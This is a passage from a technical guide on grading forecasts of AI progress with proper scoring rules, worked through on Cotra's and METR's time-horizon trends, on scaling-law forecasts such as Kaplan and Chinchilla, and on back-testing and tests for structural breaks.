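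If a grader expects structural surprises, the log score is the most sensitive test of whether forecasters allowed for them. Gneiting and Raftery say that sets of weather runs are typically too narrow because they capture only some of the sources of uncertainty, and a trend line's error band has the same problem. In their air-pressure study, the multiplier on the spread with the best average CRPS was 1.62, close to the 1.55 that the errors implied, while the best multiplier under the log score was 2.41. Both rules are proper, so the true distribution would have had the best expected score under either. But the study compared only bell curves, all of them imperfect, and the one with the best log score was wide enough to allow for the worst misses.

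Because of that sensitivity, a single outcome can decide the ranking of a group of forecasters. If the outcome is a noisy measurement near the top of a benchmark, the noise may decide the ranking. A grader who uses the log score on time horizons should therefore first widen each forecast to account for measurement error.

Statisticians also disagree about whether a forecast deserves credit for a near miss. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gave to a small interval around the truth should matter, and proved that, under regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that works this way. Atmospheric scientists wanted to reward near misses. Their case is strongest when a forecast has two humps, for example one for a steady trend and one for an acceleration. If the outcome falls between the humps, the log score penalizes the forecast heavily,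 while the CRPS gives it credit for the probability close by on both sides.

For AI forecasts, the choice of scoring rule often depends on what the forecaster published. With a full distribution, the grader can report both the log score and the CRPS. A forecast that does well on the CRPS and badly on the log score probably had tails that were too thin. If the forecaster published only percentiles, the grader can use the quantile and interval scores, but these can't measure the tails beyond the outermost percentiles. To fill part of this gap, the grader can ask each forecaster a threshold question, such as the probability of a horizon above 100 hours, and apply the log score to the answer.

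### The cost of leaving out doubt about the model

A forecaster who publishes a trend model's distribution, while privately doubting the model, does not need a special penalty. Let F be the distribution from the model and G the wider one that the forecaster would hold if the model failed, and let ε be the probability of failure. The forecaster's actual belief is then a mixture forecast, a weighted average of the two:

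$$M = (1-\varepsilon)\,F + \varepsilon\,G$$

A proper rule gives the best expected score for publishing M, because M is what the forecaster believes. The expected cost of publishing F instead depends on the rule. Under the CRPS it is

$$\int\big(F(y)-M(y)\big)^2dy = \varepsilon^2\int\big(F(y)-G(y)\big)^2dy$$

so it shrinks with the square of the doubt, and someone with a 10% doubt pays a hundredth of what someone certain of G would pay for publishing F. Under the log score, the cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of F from M. When G puts most of its probability far out in the tail of F, that cost grows roughly in proportion to ε. Small doubts about the model therefore matter much more to a forecaster under the log score.

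With the log score, the mixture also limits how much worse you can do than F or G alone. Its density is at least (1 − ε) times that of F and at least ε times that of G, so its penalty exceeds F's by at most −ln(1 − ε) and G's by at most −ln ε. With 10% weight on G, the mixture's penalty is at most 0.11 higher than F's if the trend holds, and at most about 2.3 higher than G's if it breaks.

The same incentive applies to a published interval. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90% interval but, after allowing for a broken trend, gives it only a 75% chance of containing the outcome, with 12.5% above the top and 12.5% below the bottom. Raising the top by one hour adds 1 penalty point for width, but it removes 20 points for an hour of miss in the 12.5% of cases where the outcome is higher, saving about 2.5 points on average. The forecaster gains by raising the top until only a 5% chance remains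 above it, which is where the top of an honest 90% interval belongs.

If a grader scores a forecast as stated, the scoring rule already penalizes the forecaster for leaving out uncertainty. Deducting extra points for overconfidence would penalize the same mistake twice and encourage forecasters to publish wider intervals than they believe are right.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only on average. If two forecasters give a 1% and a 5% chance that a horizon will exceed 100 hours, their log penalties are 0.01 and 0.05 when it stays below, and 4.6 and 3.0 when it goes above. The 5% forecaster scores better in the long run if such events happen more than about 2.5% of the time. But at that rate, only one question in forty would produce one, and few AI forecasters have forty resolved questions. Over a short run of steady years, forecasters who never considered a break in the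 trend will therefore tend to rank highest.

No scoring rule can reveal doubt that a forecaster doesn't have. Someone who sincerely gives the straight line a 100% chance will publish F under every proper rule, and only the outcomes can show that this was a mistake.

### Hours or doublings

The grader also has to decide whether distance means hours or doublings. For Cotra's interval of 15 to 40 hours, the width is 25 hours or log₂(40/15) = 1.4 doublings, and the interval scores are:

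| Outcome | Score in hours | Score in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 70 | 8.0 |
| 27 hours | 25 | 1.4 |
| 100 hours | 325 | 8.0 |

An outcome of 100 hours is 2.5 times the top of the interval, and one of 6 hours is the bottom divided by 2.5. The two misses are equal when measured in doublings, but in hours the penalty for the high miss is more than four times the penalty for the low one.

The quantile score is proper on both the original scale and a logarithmic one, so propriety doesn't determine which to use. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the score stays proper if the grader first applies any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to the percentile and the outcome. An honest forecaster would publish the same percentiles under either scale, since the logarithm of an 80th percentile is the 80th percentile of the logarithm.

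The scale can still change who wins. Suppose a rival had published an interval of 5 to 25 hours and the outcome was 20 hours. Both intervals contain the outcome, so each score is the interval's width. The rival wins in hours, 20 against 25, but Cotra wins in doublings, 1.4 against 2.3. A grader who picks the scale after seeing the outcome can pick the winner, and either choice would look reasonable. The grader should write down the scale and the rule before anyone knows the result.

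Switching from hours to doublings does not change the differences between forecasters' log scores, because it shifts every forecaster's penalty on a given question by the same amount, which depends only on the outcome. It can change the differences in their CRPS, quantile and interval scores.

Doublings are a better default than hours for scoring time horizons. If forecasters keep making errors of the same proportion, their scores in hours double whenever the horizon does, so the newest questions dominate the average. Measurement error is also more uniform in doublings. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times is 1.2 doublings at any horizon, but in hours an upward error of that size adds 1.3 to a one-hour horizon and 35 to a 27-hour one. Cotra's percentiles are also nearly evenly spaced in doublings, since her median is 1.6 times her 20th percentile and her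 80th is 1.67 times her median.

There are good reasons to score in hours. A planner who fears being surprised by capable systems may care more about outcomes above the forecast than below it, and scoring in hours gives those misses more weight. Doublings aren't neutral either, because Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold increases in the horizon are much easier than others. But a grader who prefers hours for either reason can say so in advance, and should expect one or two large outcomes to dominate the results.

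### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's forecast, published on 14 January on her blog Planned Obsolescence, was for the longest 50% time horizon reported by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026. Her 80th percentile was "probably around 40 hours in 'reality'", though she expected that METR would be unable to accurately bound a horizon that long. If METR had reported only that a system was beyond its range, there would have been no published number to score the top of her interval against. She also noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and that adding them would change the mix of tasks somewhat.

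Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. She didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally and relied partly on the results for individual tasks. METR's data had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer thought it very plausible that AI systems would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

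She still held this view in August. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten other forecasts from the same January post, on things like playing video games, planning parties and proving theorems. It concludes that AI systems were reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on 20 November, three hours above the January median. If that were the final outcome, the January forecast's interval score would be 25 in hours and 1.4 in doublings, the lowest possible for a range of 15 to 40 hours. Its quantile scores, in hours, would be 2.4 for the 20th percentile, 1.5 for the median and 2.6 for the 80th percentile. The same forecaster's March guess would do much worse. It had no interval, but if a grader reads it as a median of at least 100 hours, its quantile score would be at least 0.94 in doublings, compared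 with 0.08 for the January median.

This comparison is imperfect because the March guess was about the kind of software tasks in METR's suite at the time, while the November figure comes from new, harder tasks. The same systems might have had much longer horizons on the old kind of task, but METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable there. A grader can fairly score the January forecast, which was about the longest horizon METR would report, but there may never be an outcome that matches the wording of the March guess. Still, if a grader had accepted Cotra's own verdict in March, the record would now show a bad miss for a forecast whose median is close to the current result.

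None of these scores is final, because the forecast's date has not arrived. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon on 20 November would reach about 35 hours by 31 December and pass 40 in the second half of January. But horizons can jump when new systems are released, so METR could publish a figure well above the trend before the deadline. An outcome of 50 hours would raise the interval score to 75 in hours and 3.0 in doublings, and an outcome of 100 hours would raise it to 325 and 8.0.

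## Score a trend or scaling-law extrapolation

Cotra published percentiles, which a grader can score directly. Most trend extrapolations come as a line and a range for its slope, so the grader first has to build the forecast distribution. To do this, the grader refits the curve to the data the forecaster had at the time and calculates an interval for the next observation. The grader then scores both this forecast and a simple baseline forecast, to see whether the first score is any good.

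### Freeze the data and refit

The frozen data should keep any errors it contained on the forecast date. METR (2026) explains that its curve fitting included a mistaken penalty term until early March 2026, so anyone grading a forecast from January 2026 should use the uncorrected horizons. METR's public repository holds data for both the original suite and the enlarged one, so a grader can recover much of what a forecaster could have seen. The frozen data should exclude any system whose horizon METR had not published by the forecast date, even if the system was already on sale.

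The data must also match the question. If the forecast is about the longest horizon of any system, the grader should fit the line only to systems that set a record, because ordinary releases would lower it. METR's comparison of the two suites includes nine systems that, when released, had the longest horizon on the original suite of any system listed. They run from GPT-4 in March 2023, at 5.4 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 289 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these nine horizons has a doubling time of 178 days, and the points scatter around it with a standard deviation s of 0.32 doublings.

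The textbook variance formula then gives a 90% prediction interval that extends on either side of the line by

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_f-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

The multiplier t is 1.9 here instead of the usual 1.64, because nine points give only a rough estimate of s. Only the last term depends on the target date x_f, and it grows with the square of the distance from the average date of the data:

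| Target date | Last term | 90% interval for the line | 90% interval for the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (last data point) | 0.09 | within a factor of 1.2 | within a factor of 1.6 |
| One year later | 0.45 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Two years later | 1.09 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Five years later | 4.69 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The third column leaves out the 1 under the root, so it covers only the uncertainty about where the trend line lies. Charts often shade this narrower band. A grader who scores new systems against it will count too many misses, especially close to the data, where scatter around the line accounts for most of the error.

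Five years out, the line reaches about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. The interval runs from about 1,500 to 11,000 hours, which is narrow for a quantity that has to double nearly ten more times. It is narrow because the formula assumes the line stays straight. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months, which Kinniment and colleagues report as the current pace, the outcome would be more than thirty times the top of the interval.

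For 20 November 2026, the day Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, the same line gives 13.6 hours with a 90% interval of 8 to 23 hours, so the reported value falls just above the interval.

### METR's March 2025 trend

A forecast from eight months before that last data point did much worse. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, fitted a straight line to systems released from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The newest system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in late February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes. At that pace, the horizon would double 3.0 times in the 634 days from its release to 20 November 2026, reaching about eight hours.

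The paper's range for the doubling time gives a first interval for the forecast horizon. A doubling time of 249 days allows 2.5 doublings and a horizon of 5.8 hours, while 171 days allows 3.7 doublings and a horizon of 13 hours. The measured horizon, 27 hours, is about twice the top of that interval.

But that range doesn't allow for the next system landing above or below the line, so it isn't a prediction interval. Kwa and colleagues got it from a bootstrap over tasks and attempts but not over AI systems. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 doublings. If new systems scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.4, somewhat more than the nine records above, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. A reasonable working forecast is therefore a normal distribution centred on 3.0 doublings with that standard deviation. Its 90% interval runs from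 2.2 to 3.8 doublings, or 4.5 to 14 hours.

The outcome was 4.75 doublings, which is z = 3.5 standard deviations above the centre. The forecast gave an outcome that high or higher about one chance in 4,300. The three penalties are:

$$\text{LogS} = \ln\!\big(0.5\sqrt{2\pi}\big) + \frac{3.5^2}{2} = 0.23 + 6.13 \approx 6.4$$

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\Big[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big] = 0.5\,(3.50 + 0.00 - 0.56) \approx 1.5$$

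$$\text{IS}_{0.1} = 1.64 + 20 \times (4.75 - 3.82) \approx 20$$

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. Graders who treat the log score as a reward would write −6.4.

These scores mean little without a rival. The easiest one to beat assumes no change, so that the horizon stays at one hour. A harder one was in the paper itself. Kwa and colleagues reported that the systems of 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, which would have taken the horizon to about 68 hours. With the same standard deviation of 0.5 for all three, the penalties are:

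| Forecast made in March 2025 | Centre | Log score | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 45.4 | 4.5 | 80 |
| Trend since 2019 (212 days) | 8 hours | 6.4 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Trend in 2024 only (104 days) | 68 hours | 3.9 | 1.1 | 12 |

The long-run trend had skill, since its CRPS is a third of the no-change forecast's. It still scored worse than the faster trend, which was also far off, in the other direction. The equal widths are unfair to the faster trend. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in it because it rested on only six systems, and a forecaster who accounted for that would have used a wider curve. With a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, its log penalty falls to 1.7.

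Two choices in this calculation favour the long-run trend. The first is starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon of one hour. Kwa and colleagues noted that this system and OpenAI's o1 were above the fitted line, though the gap was hard to distinguish from noise. Starting from the line would have given less than eight hours. The second is using an outcome measured on a harder set of tasks, so the horizon on the 2025 tasks was probably longer than 27 hours.

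Kwa and colleagues forecast with 80% confidence that a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, would arrive between late 2028 and early 2031. They stated that this range ignored future changes in the trend and the gap between their tasks and real work, which together made up most of their uncertainty. They also thought that training systems to act over many steps was more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it down. The warning was right, but nobody can score it because they gave it no probability. A grader should record the 6.4 under the label "as stated" and note that, by most later estimates, the doubling time had moved outside the range of 171 to 249 days.

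The one-month forecast has not resolved, but it looks likely to miss too. Going from 27 hours to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which at the current pace would be complete around September 2027. Even if growth slowed to the originally estimated doubling time of 212 days, the date would be around the end of May 2028, before the 80% interval begins.

### Which stretch of the past to fit

After this result, it is tempting to conclude that a forecaster should always extend the most recent trend. Later forecasts for the same date don't support that. In August 2025, on the forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for its enlarged suite, depending on the first year of data. Each forecast below starts from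 the longest horizon that METR had measured by then, GPT-5's 138 minutes or Claude Opus 4.5's 320:

| Forecast made | Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for 20 November 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days | 26 hours | 0.1 too low |
| January 2026 | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 19 hours | 0.5 too low |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 36 hours | 0.4 too high |
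| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 90 hours | 1.7 too high |

The shortest stretch gave the better forecast in March 2025 but the worst by January 2026, although the harder tasks behind the 27-hour figure may explain part of the overshoot. The August forecast was almost exactly right, but its doubling time came from less than eight months of releases, so its accuracy must have been partly luck.

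The three January forecasts differ by a factor of nearly five. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts of 25 to 55 hours, a factor of about two. The choice of starting year therefore added more uncertainty than the interval for any one starting year. A grader who refits a forecaster's trend should use the forecaster's starting year. If the forecaster didn't give one, it is fair to score the forecast from several starting years and publish all the scores.

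### Scoring a scaling law

The procedure for a scaling law is the same, with training runs in place of released systems. The frozen data are the losses of the pilot runs, and the next observation is the loss of the large run. Zhao and Ren recommend holding out some of the pilot sizes to test whether the curve predicts beyond the runs used to fit it, and repeating runs with different random seeds to measure the scatter. If the errors at the held-out sizes drift steadily in one direction, the developer can learn before paying for the large run that the slope or the floor is changing.

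A trend that fits well in one range may not hold outside it. Error starts on a plateau when data are scarce, declines as a power law in the middle, and flattens as it nears the irreducible error, so a single exponent describes only the middle range.

Forecasters fit the logarithm of the excess loss above a floor, but nobody can observe that excess because the floor is itself an estimate. The two floors in the earlier example, 1.5 and 2.0, gave forecasts of 1.83 and 2.04 for the same large run. If the run reaches a loss of 1.95, the second forecast is closer, missing by 0.09 against 0.12. But it can't be scored on log excess loss, because 1.95 is below its floor. Scoring the loss itself avoids this problem. A suitable baseline is the loss of the largest pilot run, or a power law with no floor.

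The best-known scaling-law forecast was wrong about how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range. They estimated that the best use of ten times the compute was to make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

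Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models. They found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. For a thousandfold increase, the earlier rule gives a model 155 times larger, while theirs gives one 32 times larger. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It did better on most tasks than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

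Researchers have since disagreed about why the two rules differed. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the OpenAI team's schedule for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older rule and found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential. They traced the gap to how the older study had counted the compute used by the model's last layer, how long it had warmed up the learning rate, and how it had tuned the optimizer at different sizes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap to the older study's use of small models and a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers), which make up a large share of a small model's parameters.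 The explanations overlap, and both mean that a frozen scaling law should include the training recipe and the way its developers counted parameters and compute, because a grader can't tell what the formula forecast without them.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the newer law in three ways. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the data for the third from the published charts. The reported formula fitted these data badly and disagreed with the first two methods. Its confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so these were about 35 times too narrow. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, the result agreed with the other two methods and still supported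 the central finding that model and data should grow equally. A grader can check a forecast's intervals before the outcome is known by comparing their width with the number of runs behind them.

### Why a forecast of loss need not forecast a capability

A developer could forecast the loss of the next model to the second decimal place and still be surprised by what the model can do, partly because small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in task success. If a task has fifty steps and a system must get all of them right, it succeeds 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, 8% at 95%, and 61% at 99%. As accuracy per step improves smoothly, the task score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Zhao and Ren note that nonlinear scoring can make an ability appear to emerge suddenly in this way. It also magnifies small forecasting errors. Someone who expected 98% accuracy per step when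 the truth was 99% would have forecast a 36% success rate instead of 61%.

The other reason is that much of what makes a system capable happens after the training that a loss curve describes. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 could come from reinforcement learning on the outcomes of tasks, which rewards a system for finishing the job. They also point to systems such as o1 that use more compute while answering. Neither appears in the formula for loss. The software around a model matters too. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good results from each of two systems and made only minor changes for the rest. They say that such work can make a very large difference.

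Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The same loss curve could therefore accompany fast progress in one field and slow progress in another.

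Converting a loss forecast into a time-horizon forecast requires a second fitted relation, which has its own error. Suppose each fall of 0.1 in loss goes with two doublings of the horizon, and systems scatter around that relation with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. If the loss forecast has a standard deviation of 0.01, it contributes only 0.2 doublings, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.54. Nearly all the uncertainty about the capability comes from the second relation, so a better loss forecast would hardly reduce it. A grader should score the loss and capability forecasts separately, since a good score on loss is little evidence of a good score on capability.

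### Back-testing

A grader can test a forecasting method by running it on past data, since a single resolved forecast can't show whether the method is any good. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (2025) describes the usual scheme with Australian mortality data. The first fit uses the years 1921 to 2000 and forecasts each of the next twenty years. The second adds 2001 and forecasts the remaining nineteen, and so on until the data run out in 2020. Of the 210 forecasts this produces, twenty are for one year ahead, nineteen are for two years ahead and only one is for twenty years ahead.

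The grader should therefore score each lead time separately, and METR's 2025 records show how much that matters. Both sets of forecasts below use the 212-day doubling time. The first starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 56 minutes in METR's later data, and never updates. The second starts again from each new record:

| System | Measured (original suite) | Forecast from February 2025 | Error in doublings | Forecast from the previous record | Error in doublings |
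|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 min | 66 min | +0.5 | 66 min | +0.5 |
| Grok 4 | 109 min | 87 min | +0.3 | 124 min | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 min | 95 min | +0.3 | 119 min | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 96 min | +0.5 | 115 min | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 135 min | +0.4 | 194 min | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 137 min | +1.1 | 176 min | +0.7 |

The one-step forecasts look fairly accurate. Three of the six were too high, by no more than 0.2 doublings, and the other three were too low by 0.3 to 0.7. The forecasts that never updated were too low every time, and the last was too low by a factor of two. Restarting from each record hides a wrong slope because each restart removes the accumulated error. Someone who wants to forecast horizons two years ahead should back-test two-year forecasts, even though there will be far fewer of them.

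Back-tests can only reveal the kinds of failure that have already happened. Kwa and colleagues ran something close to a back-test in reverse. They fitted a line to systems from 2023 to 2025, using only their longer tasks, and checked whether it also described progress since 2019. The doubling times were 191 and 212 days, about 10% apart. The line could have failed this check, so the match was a real success, but it had no bearing on whether the pace would hold after 2025.

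The record was also too short to give a good estimate of how often trends break. The six years from 2019 to early 2025 contain only three separate stretches as long as the forecast's 21 months. Even if none of the three had contained a break, a method whose trends broke in 63% of such stretches would still produce three unbroken ones in a row one time in twenty. Epoch AI had the same problem with a benchmark called WeirdML V2. It found no acceleration, but it had only about one year of results from before reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem before answering), so it had little power to detect a break.

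A grader can partly make up for this by back-testing the method on related series that did change pace. Training compute is one example. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and a later estimate of 6 to 10 months. The two estimates may differ partly because the studies chose different systems. But a forecaster who had extended the first pace for five years would have expected nearly 18 doublings, while the later estimate implies 6 to 10.

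## Tell parameter error from structural error

The METR trend of March 2025 missed badly, but its score doesn't show why. Kwa and colleagues may have had the right kind of curve with the wrong doubling time, or there may be no single doubling time that describes what happened.

### Splitting the log score

Let q be the true distribution of outcomes and p_θ the forecast that the model gives when its constants have the values θ. The forecaster fitted the constants θ̂. Among all possible values, θ* brings the model closest to the truth, meaning that it gives the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The expected log penalty has three parts:

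$$E_q[-\ln p_{\hat\theta}(x)] = \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{D(q\,\|\,p_{\theta^*})}_{\text{structural}} + \underbrace{D(q\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}) - D(q\,\|\,p_{\theta^*})}_{\text{parameter}}$$

H(q) is the average penalty for publishing the true distribution, and no forecaster can expect to do better. The fitted forecast's expected penalty exceeds H(q) by its divergence from the truth, D(q‖p_θ̂). Adding and subtracting D(q‖p_θ*) splits this excess into the divergence of the model family's best member, p_θ*, and the additional divergence of the fitted member. The first part can't be negative because no divergence is, and the second can't be negative because θ* has the smallest divergence in the family by definition.

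In the earlier example, a forecaster started from 5 hours and expected a doubling every six months, but each doubling took three quarters as long as the one before. Suppose that systems scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings and that the forecaster knew this. The excess penalty at each date is then the squared gap between the curves, in doublings, divided by 2 × 0.4²:

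| Months ahead | True curve (doublings) | Forecast line | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 12 | 2.41 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 18 | 4.82 | 3.00 | 4.34 |
| Total excess penalty | 0 | 10.9 | 2.1 |

The best straight line from 5 hours has a doubling time of 4.1 months. It still loses 2.1 points, which is the structural error, and the forecast's remaining 8.8 points of loss are parameter error. Although growth never followed a straight line, this doubling time would have removed four fifths of the loss over these eighteen months.

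If the grader had only the outcome at eighteen months, a line with a 3.7-month doubling time would match it exactly, and the whole miss would look like parameter error. A single outcome can't show structural error in a model flexible enough to fit it, so the grader needs outcomes at several dates.

In practice nobody knows q or θ*. The grader can estimate θ* by refitting the model with the outcomes included, but the refit also fits the noise. Even if the original constants were exactly right, refitting would lower the total log penalty by about half a point per constant on average. The structural error is harder to estimate because H(q) is unknown, but a rival model can give a lower bound. If a rival r has a lower expected penalty than the best member of the family, the difference is D(q‖p_θ*) − D(q‖r), which can't exceed the structural error. Failing to find such a rival is only weak evidence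 that the structural error is small, since the grader may not have tried the right one.

### Refit the old curve

The quickest test is to add the outcomes to the frozen data, refit the same kind of curve and see how far the constants move. For the line through the nine record horizons, adding the 27-hour horizon from November 2026 as a tenth point shortens the doubling time from 178 days to about 165, which is within the original 90% range of about 160 to 200. It also raises the scatter from 0.32 doublings to 0.41. The new point was 2.5 standard errors from the forecast, and a gap that large in either direction would happen about 4% of the time if the line were right. Parameter error and chance are enough to explain a miss of this size, though the harder tasks behind the 27-hour figure may mask a larger one.

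If the refitted constants land far outside their original range, the forecaster's interval was too narrow or the trend changed. METR's January 2026 fit to systems from 2023 onwards gave a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, which doesn't overlap with the 171 to 249 days that Kwa and colleagues gave. But the doubling time in METR's fit to everything since 2019 was well inside the original range. A fit to the whole record averages the slow years and the fast ones, so its constants can stay within range even when the pace has changed.

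METR's change of tasks also explains part of the gap, because the doubling time since 2023 on the original suite was only just outside that range. To show that the pace itself changed, a grader needs a test designed to detect breaks in a trend, and preferably other measures of capability too.

### Look for a break

Economists have studied breaks for decades because their models fail at them so often. The economists Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, list seven sources of forecast error. The middle column below matches them to the terms used so far:

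| Source | Kind of error | Usual effect on the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Level or trend shifts after the forecast | Structural | Average error moves away from zero |
| The series starts responding differently to its own past | Structural | Often no effect on the average, and hard to detect |
| Level or trend was already wrong in the past data | Structural | Average error moves away from zero |
| Wrong choice of lags or similar terms | Structural | Often no effect on the average |
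| Mismeasured data, especially at the starting point | Measurement | Can move the average away from zero |
| Estimated constants | Parameter | Mainly more spread |
| Unpredictable events | Chance | More spread |

Clements and Hendry conclude that unanticipated shifts in level or trend are the main cause of systematic forecast failure. Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, had already found that other sources seem to cause fewer problems. The first thing to look for is therefore a run of errors with the same sign. If a series jumps once, the gap between outcome and forecast, measured in doublings, stays constant. If the growth rate changes, the gap widens steadily, and if growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens at an increasing rate.

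The table can mislead a grader who has only one frozen trend line. Errors in estimated constants mainly add spread across many separate forecasts, but a single badly estimated slope produces errors of one sign that grow steadily, as a change of pace does. In the earlier back-test, the forecasts that never updated were too low six times out of six, which fits either explanation. If the slope would have to be wrong by far more than its standard error to produce these misses, a change of pace is the better explanation.

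Comparing a forecast with a simple rule also helps. Clements and Hendry compare a fitted economic model with a rule that expects the next period's growth to equal the last period's. Neither method can foresee a structural break. After one, the fitted model repeats the same average error in every period, while the simple rule's error fades because the latest growth already reflects the change. The rule's forecasts are noisier, though, because they also carry forward the last period's random variation. If such a rule keeps beating a trend line over several releases, the trend has probably shifted.

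In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each. One was a straight line, another allowed one bend, and a third gave separate lines to reasoning models and all other models. The other five curved upward at various rates, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, measured its errors on later releases, then added one more observation and repeated both steps. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead.

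On the first three measures, two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the WeirdML index, which has a short record, a single line did best. The agreement among the first three measures matters for METR's trend because neither the capabilities index nor the mathematics index depends on METR's choice of tasks.

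The result is good evidence that a single line was the wrong shape for 2023 to 2026, but weaker evidence that a forecaster should have known, because nobody in 2023 could have separated reasoning models from the rest. Epoch AI warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more computing power when answering and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Clements and Hendry note that structural breaks are usually easier to understand afterwards than when they happen.

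Epoch AI could not determine how fast progress is now. When it left out single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to test whether the ranking of the shapes changed, several upward-curving shapes did nearly as well as the pair of lines.

### Compare rival shapes

The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data mentioned earlier, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how much can depend on that unsettled choice. It estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each task together, much as examiners score pupils and questions on a common scale, and then fits four curves to ability over time. Horizons grow exponentially under the linear curve. The quadratic accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the answer with 95% probability if the model is right:

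| Curve | Date of a one-month horizon (95% credible interval) | Date of a 125-year horizon (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
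| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic intervals for 125 years overlap by only nine months, and their averages are more than two and a half years apart. Yet the curves' total log scores on held-out results differ by at most about six points. The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the analyst's starting assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

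The near-tie is partly due to leave-one-out scoring, which predicts each past result from all the others, including later ones. It therefore measures how well a curve fills gaps in the record. Forecasting is harder, so Epoch AI predicted later data using only earlier data. Even with this stricter test, it could not choose between the accelerating curves.

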